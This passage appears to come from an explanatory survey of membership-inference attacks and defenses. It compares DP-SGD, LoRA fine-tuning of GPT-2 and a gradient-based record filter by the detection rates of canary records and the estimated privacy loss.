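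Raising DP-SGD's accuracy from 91.1% to 91.8% increased the canaries' TPR from 9.5% to 63.2%. For a single record, those rates would correspond to d values of about 1.8 and 3.4, so the underlying separation only roughly doubled. Aerni and colleagues, following Feldman, suggest that the last few points of accuracy may require memorising rare images.

Jebreel and colleagues argue that attacks are weak under realistic conditions, so strong differential privacy often sacrifices accuracy needlessly. The results for ordinary images in the table partly support this argument, but the results for canaries do not.

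### Limiting influence without noise

Developers can also restrict what a record can change in the model. LoRA, a common way to fine-tune language models, keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* reports that its attack detected 82.6% of members when GPT-2 was fully fine-tuned on a set of news articles, and 1.5% when it was fine-tuned on the same articles with LoRA. However, LoRA also restricts how closely the model can fit the articles as a whole, so this result does not show whether detection fell because single records had less influence or because the model learned less overall.

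Modi and colleagues removed the most influential records during training. After each pass through the data, their filter dropped the few records in each class whose gradients had the largest single component. In total, this removed 8% of MNIST and 10% of CIFAR-10. When they combined the filter with DP-SGD at ε = 10, the estimated ε for the canary built along the direction of least variation fell to zero on both datasets, and test accuracy fell by less than one percentage point.

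They also tested the filter without differential privacy, using 500 mislabelled CIFAR-10 images as canaries and the label-only attack that had defeated HAMP. The attack detected 0.95% of the canaries, compared with 28.5% under HAMP. Deleting exposed records can expose others, which is known as the privacy onion effect. In an audit on DP-SGD models, however, no ordinary record became as exposed as the canary had been without the filter.

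The filter protects only against records it flags as unusual. Modi and colleagues also simulated attackers who could choose the gradients of planted records directly, which is more than most real attackers could do. In one such test on MNIST, the estimated ε, calculated without extrapolation, was 1.8 without the filter and 4.2 with it, the highest estimate possible with 400 models. Clipping does not have this weakness because it applies to every record.
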